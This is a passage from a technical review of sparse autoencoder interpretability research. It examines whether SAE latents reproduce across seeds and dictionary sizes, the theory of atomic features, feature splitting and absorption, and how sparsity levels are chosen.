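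Zhang and Wang found an example in two latents from a dictionary of about 65,000 for Pythia-160M. One fires on "the", and the other on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions have a cosine similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions have a similarity of only 0.21. In a sample of text, the first latent fired 316 times and the second 57 times, but they fired together on only seven tokens. When Zhang and Wang added either direction to the model's activations where neither latent was active, both had a similar effect on the next-word predictions.

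Decoder directions alone would not reveal this kind of combination. By the threshold that Leask and colleagues used for GPT-2, the two latents would count as repeats of each other, even though they mostly fire on different words. A meta-SAE would probably find similar parts in both, because its input doesn't include when a latent fires.

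## Do the same features come back when a dictionary is retrained?

An SAE starts training from random weights, and a number called the seed determines those weights. If training reliably found the features that a model uses, two dictionaries of the same size, trained on the same activations with different seeds, would contain the same latents. A canonical set of units must at least be the same for every seed, because otherwise it would not be unique.

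### Pairing the latents of two dictionaries

Latents have no natural order, so latent 12 in one dictionary may correspond to latent 3,000 in another. To pair them, Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) calculated the cosine similarity between every latent in one dictionary and every latent in the other. They then used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity.

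Paulo and Belrose paired the latents twice, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. A latent counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each. They call the remaining latents orphans. The 0.7 threshold is not entirely arbitrary here, because the similarities fell into two groups, one high and one low.

One-to-one pairing is stricter than matching each latent to its nearest neighbour. If two latents in one dictionary both resemble the same latent in the other, only one of them can be paired with it. Still, the two methods gave almost the same share of matches.

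### How many latents two runs share

Paulo and Belrose trained two TopK dictionaries of about 33,000 latents on one layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. Dictionaries of 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model, shared 30%.

Training more dictionaries reduced the number of orphans only slowly. With nine runs on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some orphans had convincing labels. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a test of how well it predicted when the latent fired. The latent paired with it in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on word fragments. A single run can therefore miss latents that a researcher would find interpretable,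 although shared latents had better labels on average.

The overlap was lower in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, and it rose with longer training. Dictionaries trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK dictionaries, even at similar sparsity. Leask and colleagues used smaller dictionaries without TopK, which helps explain why they found matches for 94% of latents in GPT-2 Small.

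Absorption is probably not the main cause of the disagreement between runs. Letting more latents fire at once reduces absorption, but it made the runs agree less.

### Why the 2023 figure looks more encouraging

Bricken and colleagues had earlier reported a median correlation of 0.72 between latents from two separately trained language models. This is close to the 0.7 threshold, but the two numbers measure different things.

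They compared when latents fire, not their directions, because the coordinates of the two models' activations had no fixed relation to each other. For each of 4,096 latents, they found the latent in the other dictionary whose activations on the same text correlated most strongly with its own. Several latents could share the same match. The median of these correlations was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the models' neurons.

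A median correlation of 0.72 means that half of the latents had no counterpart above that level, not that 72% of the features came back. The dictionaries were small and trained with an L1 penalty, which both favour agreement. Bricken and colleagues suggested that the low correlations might reflect different splits of the same features or real differences between the two models. Paulo and Belrose retrained a dictionary on one model, which rules out the second explanation.

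Latents that fire together can also differ in what they add to the model's output. The most extreme pair fired on abbreviations of the journal name *PLOS ONE* with a correlation of 0.98, but their effects on next-token scores were negatively correlated. Both strongly raised the score of the full stop that comes next in such citations. They differed in their effects on other tokens, which were already unlikely, so the difference may have had little effect on the models' predictions.

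Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic test of an SAE. They report a third figure, an average similarity of 0.80 between paired latents in TopK dictionaries trained on a language model. Many latents could still be orphans at that average. For example, if 60% of pairs matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80.

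Song and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect agreement. Suppose every activation is a sum of k directions, no activation can be written as such a sum in two ways, and the data contain enough different combinations. Then any two dictionaries that reconstruct every activation perfectly with k latents must be the same, apart from the order and scale of their latents. On artificial data with 16 features in eight dimensions, TopK dictionaries had an average similarity of 0.97 to the true features, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But dictionaries trained on language models leave some reconstruction error, so the theorem does not guarantee that they will agree.

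### Which latents come back

Two runs are too few to distinguish a latent that usually reappears from one that reappeared by luck. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) therefore trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one dictionary, they counted how many of the other 95 dictionaries had a decoder direction with a similarity of at least 0.7 to that latent's own. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The average latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, and relatively few latents had intermediate rates.

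Removing stable latents did far more damage than removing unstable ones, both to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's next-token predictions. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by removing random sets of latents and feeding the resulting reconstruction back into the model. Stable latents mattered more even though the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one, to account for unstable latents firing less than half as often.

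Stable and unstable latents also had different kinds of labels. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of labels for unstable latents and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4% for unstable latents and 32% for stable ones. For example, one unstable latent responded to words beginning with "Tro", and one stable latent responded to "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. Given only the labels of 100 latents, half of them stable, GPT-5 classified 88% correctly.

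Researchers may not need dozens of runs to identify which latents will return. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, predicted stability in Pythia-70M from measurements of a single dictionary. The best single predictor was how close a latent's direction lay to its ten nearest neighbours, and latents with closer neighbours tended to be more stable. Given one stable and one unstable latent, this measure ranked the stable one higher about 82% of the time, compared with 61% for how often a latent fires. The researchers had expected crowded latents to be less stable, because an isolated direction seems easier to find again.

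### A fixed plane with movable axes

An unstable latent might be noise, or it might be one of several equally good ways to describe something that every run finds. A two-dimensional example shows how the second case can arise.

Suppose that part of a model's activation lies in a plane and points in every direction within it equally often. Three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can reconstruct any point in the plane, because each point is a sum of positive amounts of the two latents it lies between. One run might place its latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Both fit the data equally well, because rotating the plane by 60 degrees turns one set into the other and leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. But each latent is 60 degrees from the nearest latents in the other run, which is a cosine similarity of 0.5. By the 0.7 threshold, the two runs share no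 latents, even though they describe the same plane.

The result is different if all the points lie at 0, 120 or 240 degrees. The first dictionary needs one latent to represent each point. The second needs two, each firing as strongly as the one latent used by the first, so its sparsity penalty is twice as high. In this case, the data determine the axes as well as the plane.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of such shared spaces in GPT-2. The directions that best summarised the unstable latents of one run summarised those of other runs almost as well. But the shared space is much larger than a plane. By a measure of effective dimension, sets of unstable latents occupied about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for stable latents. Spaces this large inevitably overlap somewhat, and the activations themselves vary more in some directions than in others, which could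 add to the overlap. The finding therefore supports the idea that runs learn different axes within a common space, but doesn't establish it for any particular latent.

Artificial data gave clearer evidence. Gerasimov and colleagues created 100 features in 32 dimensions and confined 20 of them to a single plane. The other 80 came back in nearly every run, but latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the researchers had chosen a direction for each one.

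They could recover some of the true features. They took activations on which exactly one unstable latent fired, subtracted the contributions of all the other latents, and clustered what was left. The cluster centres were closer to the true features than the latents had been. The method worked only partially and required knowing how many features the plane contained. Still, this means an unstable latent can come from a plane with real axes that the SAE failed to find, as well as from a plane without real axes.

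Two runs can also appear to agree just because their latents lie in the same plane. If eight latents from one run are evenly spaced around a plane, every direction in that plane is within 22.5 degrees of one of them, a cosine similarity of at least 0.92. Any latent in that plane from a second run would then pass the 0.7 test, wherever it pointed. This could have explained why Lim and colleagues found more matches in crowded regions, so they compared when the matched latents fired. The median correlation was 0.90, while the second-closest latents had correlations near zero, so most matched latents shared more than a similar direction.

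### Attempts to make runs agree

A simple approach is to penalise large weights, which discourages the SAE from using latents that contribute little. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried this on TopK dictionaries for Pythia-70M. Among latents that remained in use, the share found in all three runs rose from under 2% to about 35%, but about 90% of the latents stopped working. In the dictionary they examined most closely, 1,699 of 16,384 survived. At these rates, the number of shared latents rose from at most 330 to about 600, so most of the increase in the percentage came from having fewer latents. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty works largely by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary dictionary of that size for comparison.

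The result also depends heavily on training. Without the weight penalty, under 10% of their latents had a decoder match above 0.7. Lim and colleagues studied the same layer of the same model and found that 64% of latents had such a match in both other runs when 64 latents were active at once, but 3.4% did when 256 were active. Their dictionaries were half as large and trained on a billion tokens. Training length may explain part of the gap between the studies, because the share of stable latents among those Lim and colleagues could classify was 15% after 50 million tokens and 76% after a billion.

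A second approach gives the latents a fixed order. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs to reconstruct activations from the first few latents, then from progressively longer lists, so the earliest latents must be useful without the later ones. In artificial data with 100 features, average similarity between runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66, and similarity to the true features rose from 0.48 to 0.81. In Gemma-2-2B, the early latents were more similar between runs than those of Matryoshka SAEs, but average similarity over the whole dictionary was lower.

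Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, started from the conditions under which a sparse description is unique. They let latents fire negatively, so that a dictionary need not spend two latents on opposite directions, and discouraged overlap between latents likely to fire together. They also tested an encoder that revises its choice of latents over several steps. In artificial data, the complete method produced almost identical dictionaries, with an average similarity of at least 0.93. It did not carry over to Pythia-160M:

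| Type of SAE | Similarity of dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.81 | 0.40 |
| Negative firing allowed | 0.87 | 0.63 |
| Plus a penalty on overlapping latents | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| Plus a multi-step encoder | 0.80 | 0.38 |

The last column gives the number of paired latents active in both runs, divided by the number active in either. Ordinary TopK dictionaries reach only 0.40, even though their directions are fairly similar. Nelson and colleagues prove that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and still use different latents for the same activation. In a plane with latents every 60 degrees, for example, a point at 90 degrees is a weighted sum of the latents at 60 and 120, but also of those at 0 and 120. Two runs that learned identical directions could therefore still give different lists of the features present in a sentence.

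Another option is to train dictionaries as usual and combine them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations nearly as well as an ordinary dictionary and contained far fewer unstable latents. However, this training made some of the chosen latents less reproducible, which suggests that less stable directions help with reconstruction.

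### Does agreement mean that the features are right?

Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a "bare minimum" because, they argue, two different accounts of a model's mechanism cannot both be correct. Two different sets of axes can both describe the same plane accurately, but then neither is the only correct set. Disagreement between runs is therefore good evidence that a dictionary is not the only correct one, while agreement is weaker evidence that it is, because the training method can produce agreement.

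Two runs are more likely to agree if they start from the same seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. They warn that this probably contributed to an earlier result in which latents from neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 matched well.

Training can also reproduce the same mistake from different starting points. Absorption lowers the loss, so a retrained dictionary may again have a "starts with S" latent with the same gaps. In GPT-2, with about 60 latents active, 81% of the L1 design's latents were stable, compared with 52% for TopK. Yet L1 also had the most absorption in the comparison by Karvonen and colleagues. They used a different model, but the most reproducible design can evidently be a poor guide to general features. Agreement between seeds also leaves other choices untested, such as dictionary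 size and training data. Peng and colleagues looked for features that persist when these change.

Agreement between dictionaries is more informative when the training method does not guarantee it. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same kind of SAE on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, stable latents nearly disappeared. The stable latents in the real GPT-2 must therefore depend on something the model learned in training, even if they do not match its units exactly. Automated interpretability scores did not distinguish the two models well, because many latents from the random one also scored high.

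### What random baselines say about interpretability

Interpretability scores can also be high when part of the SAE itself is random. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted versions. In the first, the decoder directions stayed fixed at random values. In the second, training could change the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the third, the encoder directions stayed fixed, so training could adjust only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

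The best of these partly frozen SAEs nearly matched full training on automated interpretability. The researchers also tested how well the single best latent predicted a given property of a text, and whether changing latents could alter one fact about a city or other subject while preserving the rest. These are the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

| Version | Variance explained | Prediction from one latent | Editing facts |
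|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No restricted version matched full training on every measure. Across three layers in two models, full training was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 comparisons of prediction and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. The versions with fully fixed parts were also less interpretable. With a fixed encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7.

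The version closest to full training is also less random than its name suggests. A similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees, enough to gain a substantial learned component. The encoder can also learn, and interpretability scores depend on when a latent fires, not on its decoder direction. A latent can therefore score well even if its decoder direction is still mostly random. A good score is evidence that the latent is a useful description, but it does little to show whether training found a direction that the model uses.

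The same experiments suggest one reason why SAEs trained from different seeds learn different features. In one SAE, Korznikov and colleagues found that the variance explained had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, close to its final 0.86, while most decoder directions were still near their random starting points. If an SAE can reconstruct activations well by slightly adjusting random directions, two runs that start from different directions need not converge on the same ones.

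Good reconstruction did not guarantee correct features in artificial data either. On data with 3,200 known features of widely varying frequency, four SAE designs each explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of the tests rather than a rejection of SAEs. They propose that anyone introducing a new design report how far it outperforms partly random versions of itself.

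## Is there one correct set of features that a good enough dictionary would find?

Retraining reproduces some latents and not others, so training alone does not single out one set. A correct set might still exist, with each run finding only part of it. Whether it does depends on two questions. The first is whether, for a fixed dictionary, there is only one way to write an activation as a sum of a few of its directions. The second is whether a different set of directions could describe the same activations equally well.

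### Unique codes and unique dictionaries

An activation's code is the set of latents that fire on it, together with their strengths. Wang and colleagues use a classical condition under which codes are unique. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of directions, meaning a set in which one direction is a weighted sum of the others. If the spark is greater than 2k, no activation has two different codes that each use at most k latents. If an activation did have two such codes, subtracting one from the other would give a weighted sum of at most 2k directions that equals zero. Those directions would then be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

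In n dimensions, any n + 1 directions are linearly dependent, so the condition can hold only for k up to n/2. For GPT-2 Small, with 768 dimensions, that is 384 active latents, far more than most SAEs use. But computing the spark is NP-hard, so nobody can check the condition for a large dictionary. A simpler test guarantees unique codes if k is less than (1 + 1/μ)/2, where μ is the largest cosine similarity between any two directions. The near-duplicate latents that Zhang and Wang found make this test almost useless. With a single pair at a similarity of 0.7, it guarantees uniqueness only for k = 1, although codes may be unique even when the test fails.

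Even if each activation has only one code in a given dictionary, other dictionaries may fit the activations equally well. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) write a table of activations as a product, X = HV, where the rows of V are features and H holds their strengths. They point out that many pairs of H and V can give the same X, so only further assumptions can narrow the choice. They assume that activations are sparse, non-negative mixtures that follow a particular statistical model, and prove that a training algorithm which adjusts how easily each latent fires then recovers every true feature. On a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a practical version of the algorithm gave more consistent latents between runs than a TopK autoencoder did. The proof does not show that language models have a correct set of features of the assumed kind.

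### A theory of atomic features

Peng and colleagues make the strongest case that they do. Their starting point is a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis. They assume that there are M directions, which they call atoms, and that the model's vector for any text x is exactly a sum of at most K of them:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Here aᵢ is the direction of atom i, and zᵢ(x) is its non-negative strength. The theory also requires every dictionary it considers to be stable, which means that if v is a list of strengths with at most 2k non-zero entries, where k is the dictionary's limit on active latents, the vector it produces must be at least γ times as long as v, for some fixed γ above zero. This condition is stricter than a spark above 2k, so the theory assumes that codes are unique. If two or more latents can fire at once, the condition also excludes any dictionary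 that contains "blue", "square" and "blue square", because the third direction is a combination of the other two. SAE training does not enforce this condition.

The first theorem concerns dictionaries that reproduce every vector exactly, and it assumes that every combination of K atoms occurs in sufficiently varied proportions. Any such dictionary must use at least K latents on some input. If it has M directions and never uses more than K latents, it must consist of the atoms. If it has fewer than M directions, it must use at least 2K latents on some input. When K = 1, for example, each vector is a multiple of one atom, so a dictionary with too few directions has to build at least one atom from at least two of its directions. The theorem of Song and colleagues compared only dictionaries with the same sparsity limit, whereas this one also covers smaller dictionaries and different limits.

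Peng and colleagues explain the result with an analogy. Someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could invent the word "sidewalktree" to save space. But they would then need another word, such as "nosidewalk", to cancel the sidewalk when describing a tree on its own. They would still have two words in their vocabulary, and would need both instead of one to describe that tree. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" are therefore better if trees and sidewalks also occur apart.

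Nobody knows M for a real model, and a trained dictionary may be much too small to hold every atom. The second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers dictionaries of m latents, with m below M, that allow K active latents and come within a fixed factor of the lowest possible reconstruction error. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares over all atoms except the m most common. The dictionary recovers atom i if

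pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C is a constant that does not depend on m or M. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary grows, so larger dictionaries recover a longer list of atoms, starting from the most common. The theorem also requires that no two atoms always occur together, since no method could separate them.

The guarantee is weak. If the i-th most common atom has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary size m, so a dictionary 100 times as large is guaranteed to recover only about 10 times as many. Peng and colleagues found that SAEs trained on artificial data recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the theorem guarantees, and they suspect that a stronger theorem is possible. However, both theorems assume an exact linear structure, while real SAEs always leave some error.

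### Do features persist as dictionaries grow?

If the recovery principle holds, many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one. To test this, Peng and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million texts, using two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. They counted a latent as persistent if one-to-one matching paired it with a latent in each larger dictionary at a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

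In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 72.6% of latents were persistent for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron. Matching latents by when they fire, with a correlation of at least 0.7, gave 59.7% and 66.4%. A comparison with retrained dictionaries of the same size helps interpret these figures. For Gemini, the results were as follows:

| Latents in dictionary | Matched after retraining at the same size | Matched in every larger dictionary |
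|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% |

The smallest dictionary is easy to reproduce, but about a third of its latents seem to be summaries. These reappear when a dictionary of the same size is retrained but are missing from at least one larger dictionary. At 32,768 latents, retraining at the same size with a new random seed loses nearly as many matches as enlarging the dictionary does, even though each latent has only two larger dictionaries to match. Much of the change observed between large dictionaries may therefore come from the random seed rather than splitting.

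Common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. Among dictionaries of 16,384 latents or more, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80% to 92% of the time. Larger dictionaries also had about as many broad latents as smaller ones, plus a longer tail of narrow ones, so in these models not every latent becomes narrower as the dictionary grows. By contrast, when the researchers sorted the same vectors into clusters, all the clusters became smaller as their number increased.

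The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the atoms that are common in both. Peng and colleagues compared dictionaries of 16,384 latents trained on five collections, and found that 26% to 59% of latents matched. For comparison, they used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. At most 15% of its directions matched, and the median was 1%. This rules out the explanation that any method would find the same directions in such similar data. But PCA is a fairly weak baseline, and eight of the ten pairs of collections share some texts.

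These results are better evidence for a shared core of features than for a complete and unique set. More than half of the latents in the 32,768-latent dictionaries had no persistent match, and the theory does not establish whether those latents are rare atoms, mixtures or errors. Persistence does not prove that a latent is an atom, because the same training objective could produce the same mixture at every size. Persistence also depends on sparsity, falling to 58.7% for Gemini and 63.6% for Nemotron when the 4,096-latent dictionaries used 128 active latents instead of 32.

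The evidence also comes only from embedding models. Peng and colleagues name the internal activations of language models as a natural next test.

### How a parent latent can disappear and return

Splitting seems to contradict the recovery principle, because the broad latent of a small dictionary disappears in a larger one. Peng and colleagues reply that it should return once the dictionary is large enough. They call a latent that mixes several atoms a "molecule", and illustrate the idea with atoms for "pet", "cat" and "dog". Suppose that the three directions are at right angles, and that every input is either pet + cat or pet + dog, with all strengths equal to 1. The best directions, before scaling to length one, depend on how many latents are available:

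| Latents available | Directions | Latents that fire on pet + cat | Reconstruction of pet + cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 pet + cat + dog | The only latent | pet + ½ cat + ½ dog |
| 2 | pet + cat; pet + dog | "pet + cat" | Exact |
| 3 | pet; cat; dog | "pet" and "cat" | Exact |

A dictionary with one latent has a feature that fires on all pets. A dictionary with two latents has no such feature, although both of its directions contain "pet". The general feature can return in a dictionary with three latents.

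In this simple case, however, the parent latent "pet" need not return, because two latents already reconstruct every input exactly and a third brings no improvement. A third helps only if the strengths vary. If "pet" has strength 1 and "cat" has strength 0.5, the "pet + cat" latent leaves a squared error of 0.125, while separate "pet" and "cat" latents leave none if both are active. If only one latent may be active, the mixture is better, because the best separate latent, "pet", leaves an error of 0.25. Whether the parent returns therefore depends on the number of active latents as well as the size of the dictionary.

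Peng and colleagues found a real example among Gemini's latents for words that begin with "a". At each size, they chose the latent that best identified such words, then measured its recall on words with particular second letters:

| Latents in dictionary | Active latents allowed | Recall on "ah" | Recall on "ab" | Recall on "ap" | Recall on "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
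| 2,048 | 32 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, the broad latent fired on only about 80 of the 339 test words that begin with "ab". A narrower latent fired on 87% of them, and its direction was a mixture of the directions for "ab" and "a". The broad latent's direction was still almost entirely "a", so only its firing had changed, as in absorption. With 131,072 latents, the dictionary had one latent that fired on nearly all words beginning with "a", as well as narrower latents for the four prefixes.

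The largest dictionary in the table also allowed four times as many active latents, so this example does not show that size alone restores a lost parent. When Peng and colleagues gave smaller dictionaries the same limit of 128 active latents, the dip disappeared. They conclude that too strict a sparsity limit may be the main cause of splitting. However, they compared dictionaries of 512, 4,096 and 32,768 latents and did not include the 2,048-latent dictionary, where the broad latent had its gaps.

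They also tested whole hierarchies, using word prefixes, places and species. For each category, they chose the single best latent on half of the data and calculated its F1 score on the other half. At every level, from continents to countries and from kingdoms to genera, the average score was highest for dictionaries with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For places, they had to embed questions such as "what continent is Paris in", because no dictionary had a latent that reliably identified the continent from the name alone. Whether a general feature can be found can therefore depend on the text given to the model.

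### Which dictionary contains the parts?

Leask and colleagues broke the latents of a large dictionary into parts. Peng and colleagues instead treat the latents of their largest dictionary as stand-ins for atoms, and break the latents of smaller dictionaries into those.

Their main example is a latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary that fires on the word "transform" and also on questions about Autobots, the robots of the *Transformers* films. A weighted sum of 17 latents from the largest dictionary had a cosine similarity of 0.975 to this latent's direction. The five largest positive terms were latents for "transform", the *Transformers* franchise, change, electrical transformers and mathematical operations such as rotations. These latents have clearer meanings than the original, so in this case the larger dictionary seems to have separated meanings that the smaller one mixed together.

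Both decompositions can be accurate, because a small dictionary can mix unrelated rare concepts while a large one mixes common concepts into specific combinations. Under the atomic theory, the second kind of mixture comes from a sparsity limit that is too strict. This plausibly explains the "Einstein" latent, since the GPT-2 dictionaries in that study had only about 40 active latents on average. But Peng and colleagues chose their largest dictionary as the source of atoms and did not show that its latents have no parts. In the "a" example, each latent in that dictionary decomposes into a single atom because the latents are the atoms by definition.

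### When does the theory rule out absorption?

A third theorem extends the recovery principle to families in which a child atom occurs only with its parent. It guarantees that a large enough dictionary has latents that fire when the parent is present and when each child is present. It does not guarantee the directions, because there are many equivalent ways to describe such a family. If the parent has direction p and strength s, and the child has direction c and strength t, then for any number λ,

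sp + tc = (s + λt)p + t(c − λp)

If s and t are both 1 and λ is 0.5, the parent latent fires at 1.5, the child's direction is c − 0.5p, and the sum is still p + c. For any positive λ, both latents fire on the same inputs as before. So even if the atomic theory is true, only the inputs on which each latent fires are fixed, and there is no single correct direction for "algebra" when algebra always occurs with mathematics.

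A negative λ gives absorption, because it moves some of the parent's direction into the child latent and makes the parent latent fire less. Peng and colleagues rule this out by allowing the child to be stronger than its parent. If λ is −1, the parent latent has to fire at s − t, which is negative whenever the child is stronger, and latents cannot fire negatively. Ruling out every negative λ requires the child to sometimes be many times as strong as the parent. Their theorem ensures this by assuming that strengths are spread over the whole range from 0 to 1. They drew the strengths of parent and child independently in their artificial data, so the same is true there.

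The toy model of Chanin and colleagues lacks this property, because its parent and child always have equal strength. A dictionary can then reach zero reconstruction error with or without absorption, so the loss in the theorem would not favour either. It is unclear which case is closer to a real model. A word either starts with S or does not, so there is no obvious reason why a model would represent "short" many times as strongly as "starts with S".

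The result also depends on the loss. The theorem uses a fixed limit on the number of active latents and does not favor using fewer, whereas Dorrell studies an L1 penalty, under which an optimal dictionary never contains a latent that fires only when another one does. The L1 penalty still favors some absorption when strengths vary. Suppose that a dictionary moves a small amount ε of the parent's direction into the child's. This reduces the L1 penalty in proportion to ε. It causes an error only where the parent's strength is below ε, which is at most a share ε of the child's occurrences if strengths are evenly spread. The squared error there is at most ε², so the average error is at most ε³. For small ε, the penalty falls by more than the error rises, so the total loss is lower.

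The two theories also concern different dictionary sizes. The recovery principle applies to dictionaries smaller than M, while Dorrell's argument for endless splitting concerns dictionaries with as many latents as they can use. Finding latents that persist in dictionaries of up to 131,072 latents therefore doesn't show that splitting would eventually stop.

### How many latents should be active?

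If too strict a limit causes splitting, the theory has to include a way to find the right limit. Researchers usually treat L0 as a free choice that trades sparsity against accuracy. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue in *Sparse but Wrong* that L0 has a correct value and that most SAEs use a lower one.

They started with five artificial features, each present 40% of the time, so that two were active on average. The first tended to occur with each of the others. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. They then initialized another SAE at the correct solution and trained it with an L0 of 1.8. Its latents for the other four features each gained some of the first feature's direction. When the first feature tended not to occur with the others, these latents gained a negative amount of its direction instead. Similarly, in a language model, a latent for French poetry might include a negative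 amount of "Harry Potter" because the two rarely occur together.

Reconstruction error can favor an incorrect dictionary. With 50 artificial features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE limited to an L0 of 5 had a mean squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit. A researcher comparing the two by error at that sparsity would reject the correct one. The limit of 5 affected every latent. An L0 of 18 also produced mixtures of features but left many latents correct. Lowering L0 to 11 during training after starting too high worked, but raising it after starting too low left many latents wrong.

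Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the right L0 without knowing the features by calculating the average absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of decoder directions. This average is higher when many latents contain parts of the same features. In the artificial data, it was lowest at the true L0. In dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200. Probes that predicted labelled properties from a few latents also worked best at around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

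The figure of 200 is only a rough guide. For one Gemma layer, overlap barely changed over a wide range of L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out values that are too low. At an L0 of 750, some latents seemed to fire too often and others too rarely, which suggests that no single setting is right for all of them. The best L0 for first-letter latents in Gemma Scope was 100 or less, so the best value also depends on the property and the dictionary. The measure also assumes that the true features overlap little. If the model stores related features in similar directions, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured, the dictionary with the least overlap may not be the most accurate.

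Raising L0 also has a cost for uniqueness, since it made retrained dictionaries agree less in the tests by Paulo and Belrose.

### Choosing the shortest description

An earlier proposal sets the size and sparsity of a dictionary together. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone else, and prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given accuracy. Each active latent costs B bits for its strength and log₂ D bits to say which of the D latents it is, so one activation costs at most about

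L0 × (B + log₂ D)

Enlarging a dictionary usually lowers L0 but increases the number of bits needed to identify each active latent. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, an L0 of 65 and 7 bits for each latent's strength, the description takes 1,405 bits per token. Sending the 768 coordinates directly would take 5,376. A dictionary with one latent for every possible sequence of 128 tokens would need about 2,006. The paper gives 13,993 for this last case because it multiplies the two terms in brackets, which its formula says to add. The GPT-2 dictionary still needs the fewest bits, but it is the only one of the three that loses information.

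Ayonrinde and colleagues tested the rule on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs with the same reconstruction error. Very sparse, wide dictionaries learned nearly complete digits, and dense, narrow ones learned small fragments. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that several digits share.

The rule can also limit splitting. Suppose that two properties each occur in 10% of inputs. Adding a separate latent for their combination always lowers L0, but the new latent's activity also has to be sent. If we measure each latent by its entropy (the average number of bits needed to record whether it is active), two latents take 0.94 bits per input. If the properties are independent, they occur together in 1% of inputs, and adding the third latent raises the total to 0.95 bits. If they occur together in 8% of inputs, adding it lowers the total to 0.69 bits.

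For a parent and child, the result depends on how the sender encodes them. If the parent is present in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, always with the parent, encoding each latent separately takes 1.10 bits with both features intact and 1.01 bits with absorption, so the rule still favours absorption. Ayonrinde and colleagues also suggest arranging latents in trees, so that the sender mentions a child only when its parent is active. The intact pair then takes 0.99 bits, less than absorption. The rule therefore favours keeping the hierarchy intact only if the researcher builds one into the code.

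Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that the rule requires dictionaries with nearly equal reconstruction error, so it cannot be used to choose L0 for a dictionary of fixed size, where changing L0 also changes the error.

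## Does splitting reflect a hierarchy of concepts in the model?

Building a hierarchy into a dictionary, or into the code that describes it, makes sense only if the model's own concepts form a hierarchy. Splitting replaces broad latents with narrower ones, but this doesn't by itself show that the model has such a hierarchy, because latents can become narrower for several reasons, and only one of them involves general and specific concepts.

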